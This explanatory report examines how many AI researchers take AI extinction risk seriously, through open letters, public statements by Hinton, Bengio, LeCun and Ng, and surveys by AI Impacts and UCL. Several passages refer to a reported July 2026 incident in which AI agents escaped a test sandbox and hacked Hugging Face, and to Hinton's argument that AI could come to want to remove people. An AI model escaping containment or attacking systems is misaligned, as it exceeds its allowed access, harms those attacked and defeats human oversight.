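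Even researchers regarded as sceptics supported some work on AI risk. LeCun, the most vocal sceptic, had said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, "we still need to think about it, design precautionary measures, and establish guidelines". Eric Horvitz, whom the press also presented as a sceptic, thought that even a small chance justified some time and effort. In *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Krakovna (2015) wrote that the common ground was that hype is bad and research into potential risks is good.

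Alexander did see one serious disagreement, over whether researchers could wait to deal with the problem until it arose. They could not wait if AI went from roughly human level to far beyond it too fast for anyone to react, a possibility known as a "hard takeoff". He suspected that most researchers with opinions on the subject had not understood this possibility.

In 2015 the two sides could easily agree, because those who believed in the risk were asking only for money to pay a few salaries. Ten years later, Russell and other prominent believers wanted governments to prohibit superintelligence, and LeCun was calling the head of a leading AI company deluded for fearing it.

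### The 2023 statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, according to Roose (2023), *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, in the *New York Times*.

One stated purpose of the statement was to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the gravest risks seriously. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that even people in AI commonly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", though many would admit to concerns in private. He described the statement as a "coming-out" for some industry leaders. Private conversations could not have created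 common knowledge, because each worried researcher would still have had to guess what the others thought.

The signatories were much harder to dismiss than those of 2015. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists in the world according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook together, also signed, as did Sutton's co-author, Andrew Barto, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Horvitz signed too, fourteen years after he chaired the panel that wanted to tell the public about scientists' "overall comfort". The organisers checked each signature by email or personal contact.

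LeCun, then in charge of AI research at Meta, did not sign, nor did any of the company's leaders. Ng did not sign either.

Unlike Moravec, these people had all signed a statement that used the word "extinction", but it did not commit them to a probability, a date, a mechanism or a remedy. Hendrycks told Roose that he had kept the text short so that people who disagreed about the specific dangers, or about what to do, could all sign it. He thought a longer list of proposals would have diluted the message.

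### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Krueger recalls that all three played down the danger in the mid-2010s. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak more freely about AI's potential harms. He said then that he had expected machines to become smarter than people in 30 to 50 years or even later, but no longer thought it was so far off.

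Hinton has a separate argument, not based on timing, that such machines would be dangerous. In September 2026 he warned that AI could come to want to get rid of people without any bad actor behind it, as NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026) reported. This is the argument about people as obstacles, applied to the smaller goals a system works out for itself in pursuing the one it was given. Hinton estimates a 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction over the next three decades, according to QUT's *Does AI pose an existential risk?*.

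Bengio also seems to have changed his mind largely about timing. When LeCun called for precautions in 2015, he added that there was no hurry, citing Bengio for the view that "we have quite a bit of time". In an October 2025 statement, quoted by Hardin (2026) in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Bengio said that the most advanced systems could surpass most individuals at most cognitive tasks "within just a few years". He also said that scientists must first work out how to design AI that is "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through its own aims or through malicious use.

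Hinton's and Bengio's reversals are better evidence than two more names on a list would be. Neither man went into AI because he was afraid of it, so the comparison with astrophysicists and Mars does not apply, and both had to contradict what they had said before. But they are not entirely independent witnesses, because they worked on the same methods and saw the same surprising progress. LeCun had the same background, won the same prize and saw the same progress, but came to the opposite conclusion.

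### Where LeCun and Ng stand now

LeCun is less conciliatory than he was in 2015. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he is not worried "at all" that AI will wipe out humanity. When she asked about the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped from a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, LeCun blamed the engineers. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed".

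This is a reasonable account of the incident, but people who fear extinction could accept nearly all of it. They also expect a dangerous system to do what it was asked, in ways its makers did not foresee. LeCun differs from them in thinking such failures are "totally preventable", but one badly built sandbox is little evidence that engineers will build good ones for far more capable systems.

LeCun's main technical reason is that today's methods are weak. AI tools are "still not very good at reasoning", he said in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), and will not reach human level "for quite a while". He has founded a company, AMI Labs, to build systems without these limits. So he expects the limits to be overcome eventually, and his argument about today's tools will not cover the systems that follow. In an earlier interview with Time, he compared AI to the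 printing press, whose benefits were worth the harm that some people did with it. He conceded that anyone who thinks the risks are existential will not see this as a trade-off.

LeCun also attacks the people who give the warnings. He told Forlini that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was "completely deluded", and that effective altruists working in AI laboratories suffered from "paranoia". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members have long worried about AI. Paranoia might explain why they believe the warnings, but a reader would first need to know that the warnings were false to accept that explanation.

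Ng has changed his argument more than his conclusion. In 2015 he said that dangerous AI might be hundreds of years away. In December 2023 he told a forum at the US Senate that the chance of AI causing human extinction within a century was roughly one in 10 million, according to Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*. Hinton's figure is at least a million times higher. Across the world's population, Ng's figure comes to 830 expected deaths, few enough that ignoring the subject would be sensible, while Hinton's comes to at least 830 million. When two such prominent researchers disagree this much, a few more endorsements on either side will not help much to settle the question.

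By October 2026 Ng was talking mostly about engineering. At a conference in New Delhi, NDTV Profit reported, he called the Hugging Face attack a set of "engineering problems to be solved" and compared AI to aviation. Nobody can control an aeroplane perfectly, but engineers have made flying safe by repeatedly finding and fixing faults. This method only works if people survive the failures and can learn from them. If AI improves gradually, the early failures should be small, as the Hugging Face attack was, and Ng's comparison is a good one. If AI improves very suddenly, in a hard takeoff, the first serious failure might leave nobody alive to fix the fault. Ng and his opponents therefore disagree mainly about how much warning the early failures would give, which is close to the disagreement Alexander identified in 2015.

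### The statements of 2025 and 2026

People often cite two later statements alongside the one from 2023 as further proof that experts fear extinction, but signatories could endorse either one without saying they do.

The Future of Life Institute launched the first on 22 October 2025. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Bengio, Hinton and Russell signed, as did Prince Harry, Richard Branson and Steve Bannon (Nolan, 2025). According to a later newsletter from the institute, almost 65,000 people had signed, including eight Nobel laureates and some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

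The signatories disagree about what they signed. One of them called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban" in Asia Times. Hardin reported that Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The institute's announcement lists several concerns, including lost jobs, lost liberties and threats to national security, and ends with possible human extinction, so someone could sign out of concern for jobs while thinking extinction absurd. The Center for AI Safety called this the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety, but we learn little about machine learning from the signatures of a prince, a former White House strategist and several actors. Their signatures are better evidence that public figures can now call for a ban without embarrassment.

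More than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other companies signed the other statement, "Pacing the Frontier", released on 28 July 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI down if that ever became necessary, but did not ask for a stop or a pause. They were worried that the leading companies believe they may be close to having AI do AI research, and that nobody can say how much faster progress would then be, according to the text reproduced by the blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They wanted an international effort because they believed no single company or country can slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination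 to pace automated research*.

A person can support slowing AI development without expecting AI to cause extinction. After the Hugging Face attack, Sam Altman said the industry might have to pace development to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The risk of hacking alone would make that a sensible thing to say. Better evidence of a belief about extinction comes from people who have stated one, such as Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

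OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed "Pacing the Frontier", yet many people signed it anonymously. On the first day, 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous, nearly a quarter, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*.

### What a list can prove

The claim that "no serious researcher believes this" is false if even one does, and Russell did by 2013. Since May 2023, anyone defending the claim has had to say that the two most cited computer scientists alive are not serious researchers.

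A critic who concedes that some researchers fear extinction can still claim that few do, and a list of signatories can't refute that. In a hypothetical field of 35,000 researchers, an organiser could collect 350 signatures whether 1 per cent or 60 per cent of the field feared extinction, though the first case would take more effort. Only a survey could show which percentage was right.

The organisers of such statements also choose whom to ask. Hendrycks's group first showed its sentence to a few eminent people, including Hinton, and it then reached the big laboratories, where employees added their names. Researchers elsewhere had a different impression of the field. Sara Hooker, who led the nonprofit research laboratory Cohere for AI, told VentureBeat that existential risk had been a "fringe topic" at a major machine-learning conference a few weeks earlier, and that the few people who discussed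 it there felt marginalised. Thomas Dietterich, a pioneer of machine learning, said that most researchers outside deep learning thought industry and the press were "wildly over-reacting" to chatbots. Both accounts are impressions, as is Hendrycks's account of many people worrying in private.

Defenders can reply that they were only trying to disprove the claim that just "a handful" of experts are worried, and that a chosen list is enough to do that. They are right, as long as they claim nothing more. The Center for AI Safety claimed somewhat more when it announced that its coalition was "establishing" the risk of extinction as one of the world's most important problems. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, went further in 2025 and said that "experts want to ban it". Some experts do, but his list could not show how many do not, since people who disagree with an open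 letter seldom organise another. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, told VentureBeat that he was tempted to draft a reply to the 2023 statement but would rather get on with his work.

Critics who want to cite researchers on their side can easily find some. Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar, professors at Mila, the Montreal institute where Bengio also works, helped write *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay against the 2023 statement.

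Broad wording also makes an endorsement harder to interpret. Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an “extinction risk”* complained that the open letters of 2023 left readers with "a generic sense of alarm" and no specific route to extinction. Hendrycks's answer, that experts can share a concern without agreeing on the details, is fair. Engineers may agree that a bridge is unsafe while arguing about which part will fail first. But people can sign the same broad sentence and read it differently. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the statement, then explained on his blog that he had focused more on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war than on the word "extinction". Nobody knows how many others read it as he did. The statement is good evidence that its signatories thought AI could do enormous harm, but somewhat weaker evidence that each of them thought it could kill everyone.

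### Who gains from the warning

In New Delhi, Ng repeated Prasad's and Marcus's charges that the warnings bring the companies publicity, investment and helpful regulation. He thinks the companies want to keep out competition from free models that anyone can download. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, has suggested that some of the alarm might be marketing before the companies sell shares to the public. Jernite made a related point in 2023, when OpenAI was supporting a licensing scheme for AI while Altman threatened to leave the European Union if it regulated too much.

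LeCun's view of the motive behind the warnings is unclear. In May 2026 he told people not to listen to chief executives, because they have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". In October he said that their talk of killing everyone was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". He may mean that they exaggerate on purpose but do it badly. But if he is right about the marketing, the warnings hurt the companies, and greed is a poor explanation of why they keep giving them.

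The easiest way to test the objection is to exclude every signatory with a commercial interest in AI. That removes Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis and most of the employees who signed the 2023 statement after them. It leaves Bengio, Russell, Barto and Hinton, who had just quit his job at Google. The company heads' commercial motive cannot explain why these professors signed.

"Pacing the Frontier" does much worse on this test, since all its signatories work for AI companies. Ng could add that OpenAI and Anthropic would be unlikely to endorse a measure that hurt them. But slowing the most advanced research would first affect the companies that are ahead, whereas the rules Ng fears would burden those trying to catch up. After the wave of warnings that followed in September 2026, Constantin investigated Ng's suggestion that it was a campaign and found people imitating one another, with no sign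 of coordination.

Dietterich observed that organisations such as MIRI and the Center for AI Safety raise money by convincing donors that the danger is real. He did not doubt their sincerity, and he acknowledged that researchers like him have interests too, since they get grants by persuading governments and companies that better AI will bring benefits. LeCun has a company to promote, which aims to overcome the weaknesses he sees in everyone else's systems, and Ng runs a business that teaches people to use AI.

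### Attention and present harms

Many of the researchers who objected in 2023 complained, like Brookings, that the warning drew limited resources away from more urgent harms. Hooker wanted more attention for models that millions of people already used daily. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told VentureBeat that the people being drowned out often came from the communities that AI was already harming. Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the industry, compared the talk of extinction to an attack that floods a website with traffic until nobody else can reach it.

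The Center for AI Safety had tried to answer this criticism in advance. It said in its press release that addressing the harms people already suffer was "crucial", and Hendrycks wanted governments to deal with misinformation and malicious use as well as extinction. Riedl had noticed this but was not satisfied. He thought the organisers could sincerely care about both present harms and extinction and still draw all the attention to extinction.

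None of these critics offered figures on budgets or news coverage to show that extinction warnings had drawn money or attention away from other harms. The EU's AI Act provides a little evidence against them. Constantin pointed out that a single paragraph of its preamble lists disinformation, cyberattacks and major accidents alongside loss of control and models that copy themselves. The legislators were evidently able to address both kinds of risk, at least on paper, though how much money and staff regulators give to each would be a better test of Riedl's complaint. Even if he is right about the money, that would be a reason to spend it differently, and he allowed that there was room for concern about existential risk, though he had yet to see evidence for it that he found "highly credible".

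## What do surveys show about how many AI researchers take the risk seriously?

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who had sat on the AAAI's 2009 panel and now ran the Allen Institute for AI, published an article in *MIT Technology Review* called "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". Most people who made this claim relied on their impressions of colleagues, but Etzioni used a survey. That March the AAAI had sent it anonymously on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers it honours for long and significant work. The survey gave Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked only when "we will achieve" it.

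Eighty fellows replied, according to *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), a page by AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that has run larger surveys of its own. None of the fellows expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5 per cent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent expected it in more than 25 years, and 25 per cent said it would never arrive. Etzioni regarded 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". More than nine in ten fellows had put superintelligence beyond that horizon or ruled it out, and he concluded that few of "the people who should really know" thought AI was a threat.

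Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They began with Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the book Etzioni had attacked. Bostrom's argument was about what a superintelligent system might do once it existed, and he had written that it did not depend on a breakthrough being close, so a survey about when superintelligence would arrive could not refute it.

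Dafoe and Russell then pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone whether AI was a threat, whereas Bostrom had. In 2012 and 2013 Bostrom and a colleague sent a questionnaire to four groups of experts, including the 100 most cited AI researchers, and asked how human-level machine intelligence would affect humanity. Dafoe and Russell reported that more than half of the most-cited researchers who replied saw at least a 15 per cent chance that the effect would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". This is weaker support than it sounds, because only 29 of the 100 replied, so "more than half" could mean 15 people, and the figure combines bad outcomes with catastrophic ones.

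Etzioni's dates were also consistent with Bostrom's. More than half of Bostrom's respondents thought it would take over 25 years to reach even a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI, so his figures would have led readers to expect most of the fellows to choose "more than 25 years" for superintelligence. Russell chose that answer himself in Etzioni's survey, and Bostrom thought the experts he surveyed had given too little weight to late dates. Etzioni's reasoning would imply that neither man considered superintelligence a threat, though both did.

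Dafoe and Russell argued that a danger can be decades away and still need attention now, and gave climate change as an example. They said Etzioni could just as well have announced that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligent AI was inevitable. Etzioni had complained that gloomy predictions leave out AI's benefits, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell replied that nobody accuses nuclear engineers who study meltdowns of forgetting about cheap electricity.

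Etzioni's response, dated 2 November 2016, was friendly. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said they all agreed that scientists should use data to assess claims about AI risk, that his article had supplied some, and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He did not answer the objection that his data were about when superintelligence would arrive. His survey is decent evidence that few eminent researchers in 2016 expected it soon. It can't show how many were worried, because a fellow who feared for her grandchildren and one who thought the subject silly could both have chosen "more than 25 years".

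### Two surveys that people quote against each other

Later surveys did ask about the danger. In October 2023 AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers how likely AI was to lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording, put the chance at 10 per cent or more. The following summer a team at University College London (UCL) asked researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that about 3 per cent named existential risk.

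Campaigners can therefore cite the AI Impacts survey as evidence that half the field is alarmed, while sceptics can cite the UCL survey as evidence that almost nobody is. The surveys also differed in ways other than their results.

| | AI Impacts | University College London |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How probable is extinction, or something comparably bad, from AI? | What one thing most worries you about AI? |
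| Sample | Authors at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022 | Authors of AI-related papers in an online repository, January 2020 to February 2024 |
| Fieldwork | 5 to 24 October 2023 | 20 June to 22 July 2024 |
| Researchers contacted | 18,459 | 99,516 |
| Respondents analysed | 2,778 (15%) | 4,260 (4%) |
| Payment | $50 | None |
| Age of answers at the end of 2026 | Just over three years | Nearly two and a half years |

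The UCL team reports a response rate of 7.6 per cent, which counts everyone who started the survey. It analysed only completed surveys from people who had consented, about 4 per cent of those it invited. If AI Impacts had counted everyone who opened its survey, its rate would have been about 18 per cent. AI Impacts therefore had the higher response rate by either method, though more than four in five of the researchers it contacted did not answer.

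UCL's sample was broader, including scientists in other fields who use AI as a tool and social scientists who study it, whereas AI Impacts wrote only to people who had published at the top AI venues. AI Impacts' sample is therefore better for learning what the leading specialists think, and UCL's for learning the view of everybody working with AI. But the surveys' different questions, rather than their different samples, can explain most of the gap between 3 per cent and 51 per cent.

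### What AI Impacts asked

Nearly every respondent to the AI Impacts survey answered two questions about catastrophe. For one, they assumed that high-level machine intelligence, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist at some point. They then divided 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5 per cent, and 38 per cent of respondents gave it at least 10 per cent.

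For the other question, each respondent saw one of three versions at random. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Of those asked about AI advances in general, 47 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance. The figure was 41 per cent for those asked about AI advances within the next 100 years and 51 per cent for those asked about people being unable to control advanced AI.

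These results are not quite consistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Each person saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves, and chance could produce a gap of four points. But the question about control also produced the higher median in 2022. Describing how a disaster might happen seems to make people think it more likely, which would be odd if their answers came from settled opinions.

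The wording also covers more than extinction. A respondent who gave 10 per cent might have meant 1 per cent for everyone dying and 9 per cent for a future in which people survive but have no say in anything. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, lists this among their real weaknesses in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, and says there is some evidence that literal extinction is only a small part of what respondents have in mind. A headline saying that researchers see a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore overstates the result, which is about existential risk more broadly.

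Even so, 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. When AI Impacts asked how far concern about future AI risks was due to misunderstandings of AI research, 55 per cent answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". A researcher who thinks the public is confused about AI, and who would probably sound like a sceptic at a conference, can evidently still put the chance of catastrophe at one in twenty.

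### What UCL asked

The UCL researchers received 3,718 written answers to their question about what worried respondents most. They sorted these by hand into 51 categories, sometimes placing one answer in two or three. The largest category, malicious use, had only 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse with 9.9 per cent, misinformation with 8.8 per cent and jobs with 7.1 per cent. Existential risk had 3.4 per cent, a little behind bias and privacy and well ahead of the environment.

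Some neighbouring categories overlap with what AI Impacts asked about. "Alignment and control" had 4.0 per cent, "advanced AI" had 2.0 and "disempowerment" had 1.0. If all of these answers expressed a fear of catastrophe, and none fell into two categories, adding them to the 3.4 per cent would give 10.4 per cent, about level with malicious use. That is surely too high, since the example given for alignment is about relying on AI for important decisions without knowing whether it serves our interests, which could apply to a bank's use of AI. The true figure is between 3.4 and 10.4 per cent, and even the top of that range is far below AI Impacts' results.

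### One researcher, two answers

The same person could fit both results. Suppose a computer vision specialist answers both surveys. She thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will eventually cause extinction or something comparably bad, but she is nearly certain that fake videos will mislead voters. She therefore names fake videos when UCL asks what one thing most worries her, which the team classifies as misinformation, and answers "10" when AI Impacts asks for the probability of catastrophe. This puts her among both the 97 per cent who did not name existential risk and the 51 per cent who gave it at least a 10 per cent chance.

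Conversely, a researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent might find the thought so horrible that he names it first. The UCL survey would count him as worried about existential risk, while the AI Impacts survey would put him in the less worried half. Neither survey's figure can be worked out from the other's.

The answers within each survey suggest that many researchers are like the computer-vision specialist. The AI Impacts respondents, whose estimates of extinction risk made headlines, also rated how much concern each of eleven troubling scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came first, with 86 per cent calling it a substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system whose makers had set its goals wrongly came seventh.

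The UCL team also gave respondents a list of possible harms and let them tick several. The use of people's data without consent was among the three they chose most often. Yet when they had to name a single worry, only 4.0 per cent wrote about privacy and 1.1 per cent about training data. These answers don't show that about 95 per cent of AI researchers think privacy is unimportant, and the 3.4 per cent figure for existential risk calls for the same caution.

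A critic could still say that the specialist's answers are inconsistent. A 10 per cent chance of everyone dying is far worse than the certainty of more fake videos, so if she really believed in the 10 per cent, she would have named it first. Perhaps she typed "10" because a survey asked for a number and 10 seemed modest. This objection has some merit, but people do not worry in proportion to expected deaths. A woman whose house stands on a fault line may say that the damp bothers her most, and still answer sincerely if asked about the risk of an earthquake.

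O'Donovan and colleagues call their result a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on "long-term, speculative risks", and say that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology. This is well supported as a description of what comes to researchers' minds first, and it is strong evidence against the claim that they think of little except extinction. It does not show that they consider the risk of extinction negligible, because O'Donovan and colleagues, like Etzioni, did not ask how large they thought it was.

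The UCL team found a connection between researchers' worries about AI and their expectations of it. Just over half of the respondents agreed that AGI was inevitable, while 24 per cent disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as a concern (5 per cent against 1 per cent) and less likely to complain about hype (2 per cent against 10 per cent). They were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

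### Leading questions

In 2023, AI Impacts invited Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, to take its survey of AI researchers, but he declined after reading the questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular that respondents had to assume for some questions that high-level machine intelligence would one day exist, which not every researcher accepts. He liked some of the questions, but thought the survey focused more on how much to worry than on careful analysis of the risks.

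The objection is right that one of the two catastrophe questions assumed high-level machine intelligence. But the assumption does not seem to have inflated the answers much, because none of the three versions of the other question made it, and all three produced more answers of 10 per cent or above than the question that did.

It is harder to tell whether mentioning extinction prompts people to give higher numbers. Grace points out that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. But an experiment on forecasts of existential risk gives reason to doubt that these percentages can be taken literally. Researchers asked college graduates for the probability of extinction from AI. They told some of the graduates the odds of other unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by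 lightning, and had them answer in the form "1 in X". Those graduates gave answers nearly a million times lower than the rest.

Grace doubts that AI researchers made the same mistake. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she argues that someone whose real estimate was one in a million would be more likely to type 0 or 1 than 5. This holds only if respondents had a real estimate. Grace adds that respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI gave similar or somewhat higher numbers than the rest. If people had been confused about small probabilities, she argues, more thought should have lowered their estimates. She also knows of no other study that has found so large an effect.

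Other answers suggest that many did not. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. These are nearly the same event, but the forecasts gave it a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the forecasts differ, and they warn against treating such forecasts as a reliable guide to the truth.

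Earlier surveys that worded the question differently produced different numbers. In 2019, the median machine-learning researcher put the probability of "extremely bad" outcomes at 2 per cent. In 2022, 36 per cent of researchers in computational linguistics, a minority too large to call a fringe, agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

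Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 survey and regretted it, because it asked about extinction without saying how it would happen. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for predictions at all, since this treats researchers as though they had privileged access to the future. Grace gives two replies. The first is that governments already rely on guesses about AI whenever they decide to speed it up or restrain it, so they may as well hear the guesses of people who know the technology. The second is that people have often said that nobody who works in AI is worried, which would be a good reason for the public to relax if it were true, and even rough guesses are enough to show that it is false. The second reply is better because it doesn't depend on the guesses being accurate.

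Critics also point to AI Impacts' funders, some of whom support effective altruism and campaigns about existential risk. Grace answers that money for such surveys is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that she spent about $100,000 of it paying respondents to reduce bias. It is reasonable to consider the funding, but also the views of the UCL team, which ended its paper by urging policymakers to stop speculating about future risks and deal with present ones.

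### The people who did not answer

If worried researchers are more willing to answer a survey about AI's future, the results will exaggerate the field's worry. This selection effect can be very large. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a poll of people at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event began, their average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5 per cent, against 16.2 per cent for the researchers who answered a similar question from AI Impacts. The wording and date of the two polls also differed, but people who choose to attend an event on existential risk are unlikely to be a representative sample.

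AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered a first question, 95 per cent finished the survey, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Grace concedes that AI safety researchers were probably more likely to take part. But only 10 per cent of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about these effects little or very little, the median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was still 5 per cent.

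That is good evidence that activists did not produce the result. It also means that many respondents estimated a risk they had barely considered, as Dietterich suspected when he said that few of them were doing a careful risk analysis.

Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the AI Impacts survey because she doesn't answer strangers who ask her for more work. She guessed that busy senior people would be missing, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were indeed only 69 per cent as likely to respond as the average. But seniority made little difference to the answers, so their absence probably did not change the result much. She also complained that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences, whose authors might well have answered differently.

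None of these checks can detect people like Dietterich, who refused because of what they thought of the questions. In 2023, 58 per cent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. If one in seven of the researchers contacted refused because they thought the danger negligible, and the other non-respondents resembled those who answered, the true median estimate would fall to just under 5 per cent. About a third of the field would still put the chance at 10 per cent or more.

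About 1,000 respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome. Even if every researcher who didn't reply thought the chance was zero, those 1,000 would be more than 5 per cent of everyone AI Impacts reached. The survey therefore shows that more than a handful of researchers are worried, though it can't establish that half the field is.

### Newer answers

AI Impacts ran its survey for the fourth time in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account, reports that the group wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 per cent. The group analysed 1,580 of the replies after excluding those from people it had invited by mistake. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or comparable disempowerment rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent.

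The median estimate doubled from 5 to 10 per cent between 2023 and 2024, but opinion moved only a little towards worry. In 2023, 47 per cent of those who answered the general question gave at least 10 per cent. In 2024, 51 per cent did, across all three versions of the question. Because people tend to give round numbers, this small shift was enough to double the median. The average rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent.

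Researchers also gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, five years earlier than they had estimated in 2023. That is only a year after the end of Etzioni's "foreseeable horizon", which runs 25 years from March 2016 to 2041. High-level machine intelligence is not quite superintelligence, but the new estimate weakens the argument that the danger lies beyond that horizon.

Portfolio reports that the AI Impacts survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds the people it surveys. Interviews only partly fill this gap. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a series of interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who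 has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts and that safety staff are over-represented, so the series, like an open letter, can't show how common such views are.

More recent surveys have asked about other things. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, who judged that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nothing changed. But a catastrophe could mean either a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, so a bad enough cyberattack might qualify without killing anyone.

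*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, only 34 per cent had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and just as many had preferred faster progress. Researchers may have changed their minds between the surveys, perhaps because of the Hugging Face attack. The results may also differ because the new survey asked about "frontier" systems and the earlier one about AI as a whole, and a researcher might want to slow frontier development but speed up AI in general.

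## Whose opinion counts as expert opinion on this question?

AI Impacts and the UCL team surveyed people who publish research on AI. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on existential risk, asked their guests a similar question about the likelihood of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 guests who agreed to make their answers public, the median was 25 per cent and the average was 34 per cent. The lowest answer was 5 per cent, the same figure that the typical machine-learning researcher gave in AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

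The wording may explain part of the gap, since the summit's question covered every possible cause of extinction, including nuclear war, while AI Impacts asked only about AI. But much of the gap probably comes from who was invited to the summit. Few people who think extinction very unlikely spend their careers trying to prevent it, and the organisers acknowledged that this probably skewed their figures. A critic from the same field complained that they had also picked guests who agreed with a particular set of ideas. One of the organisers accepted this as fair for an event about existential risk.

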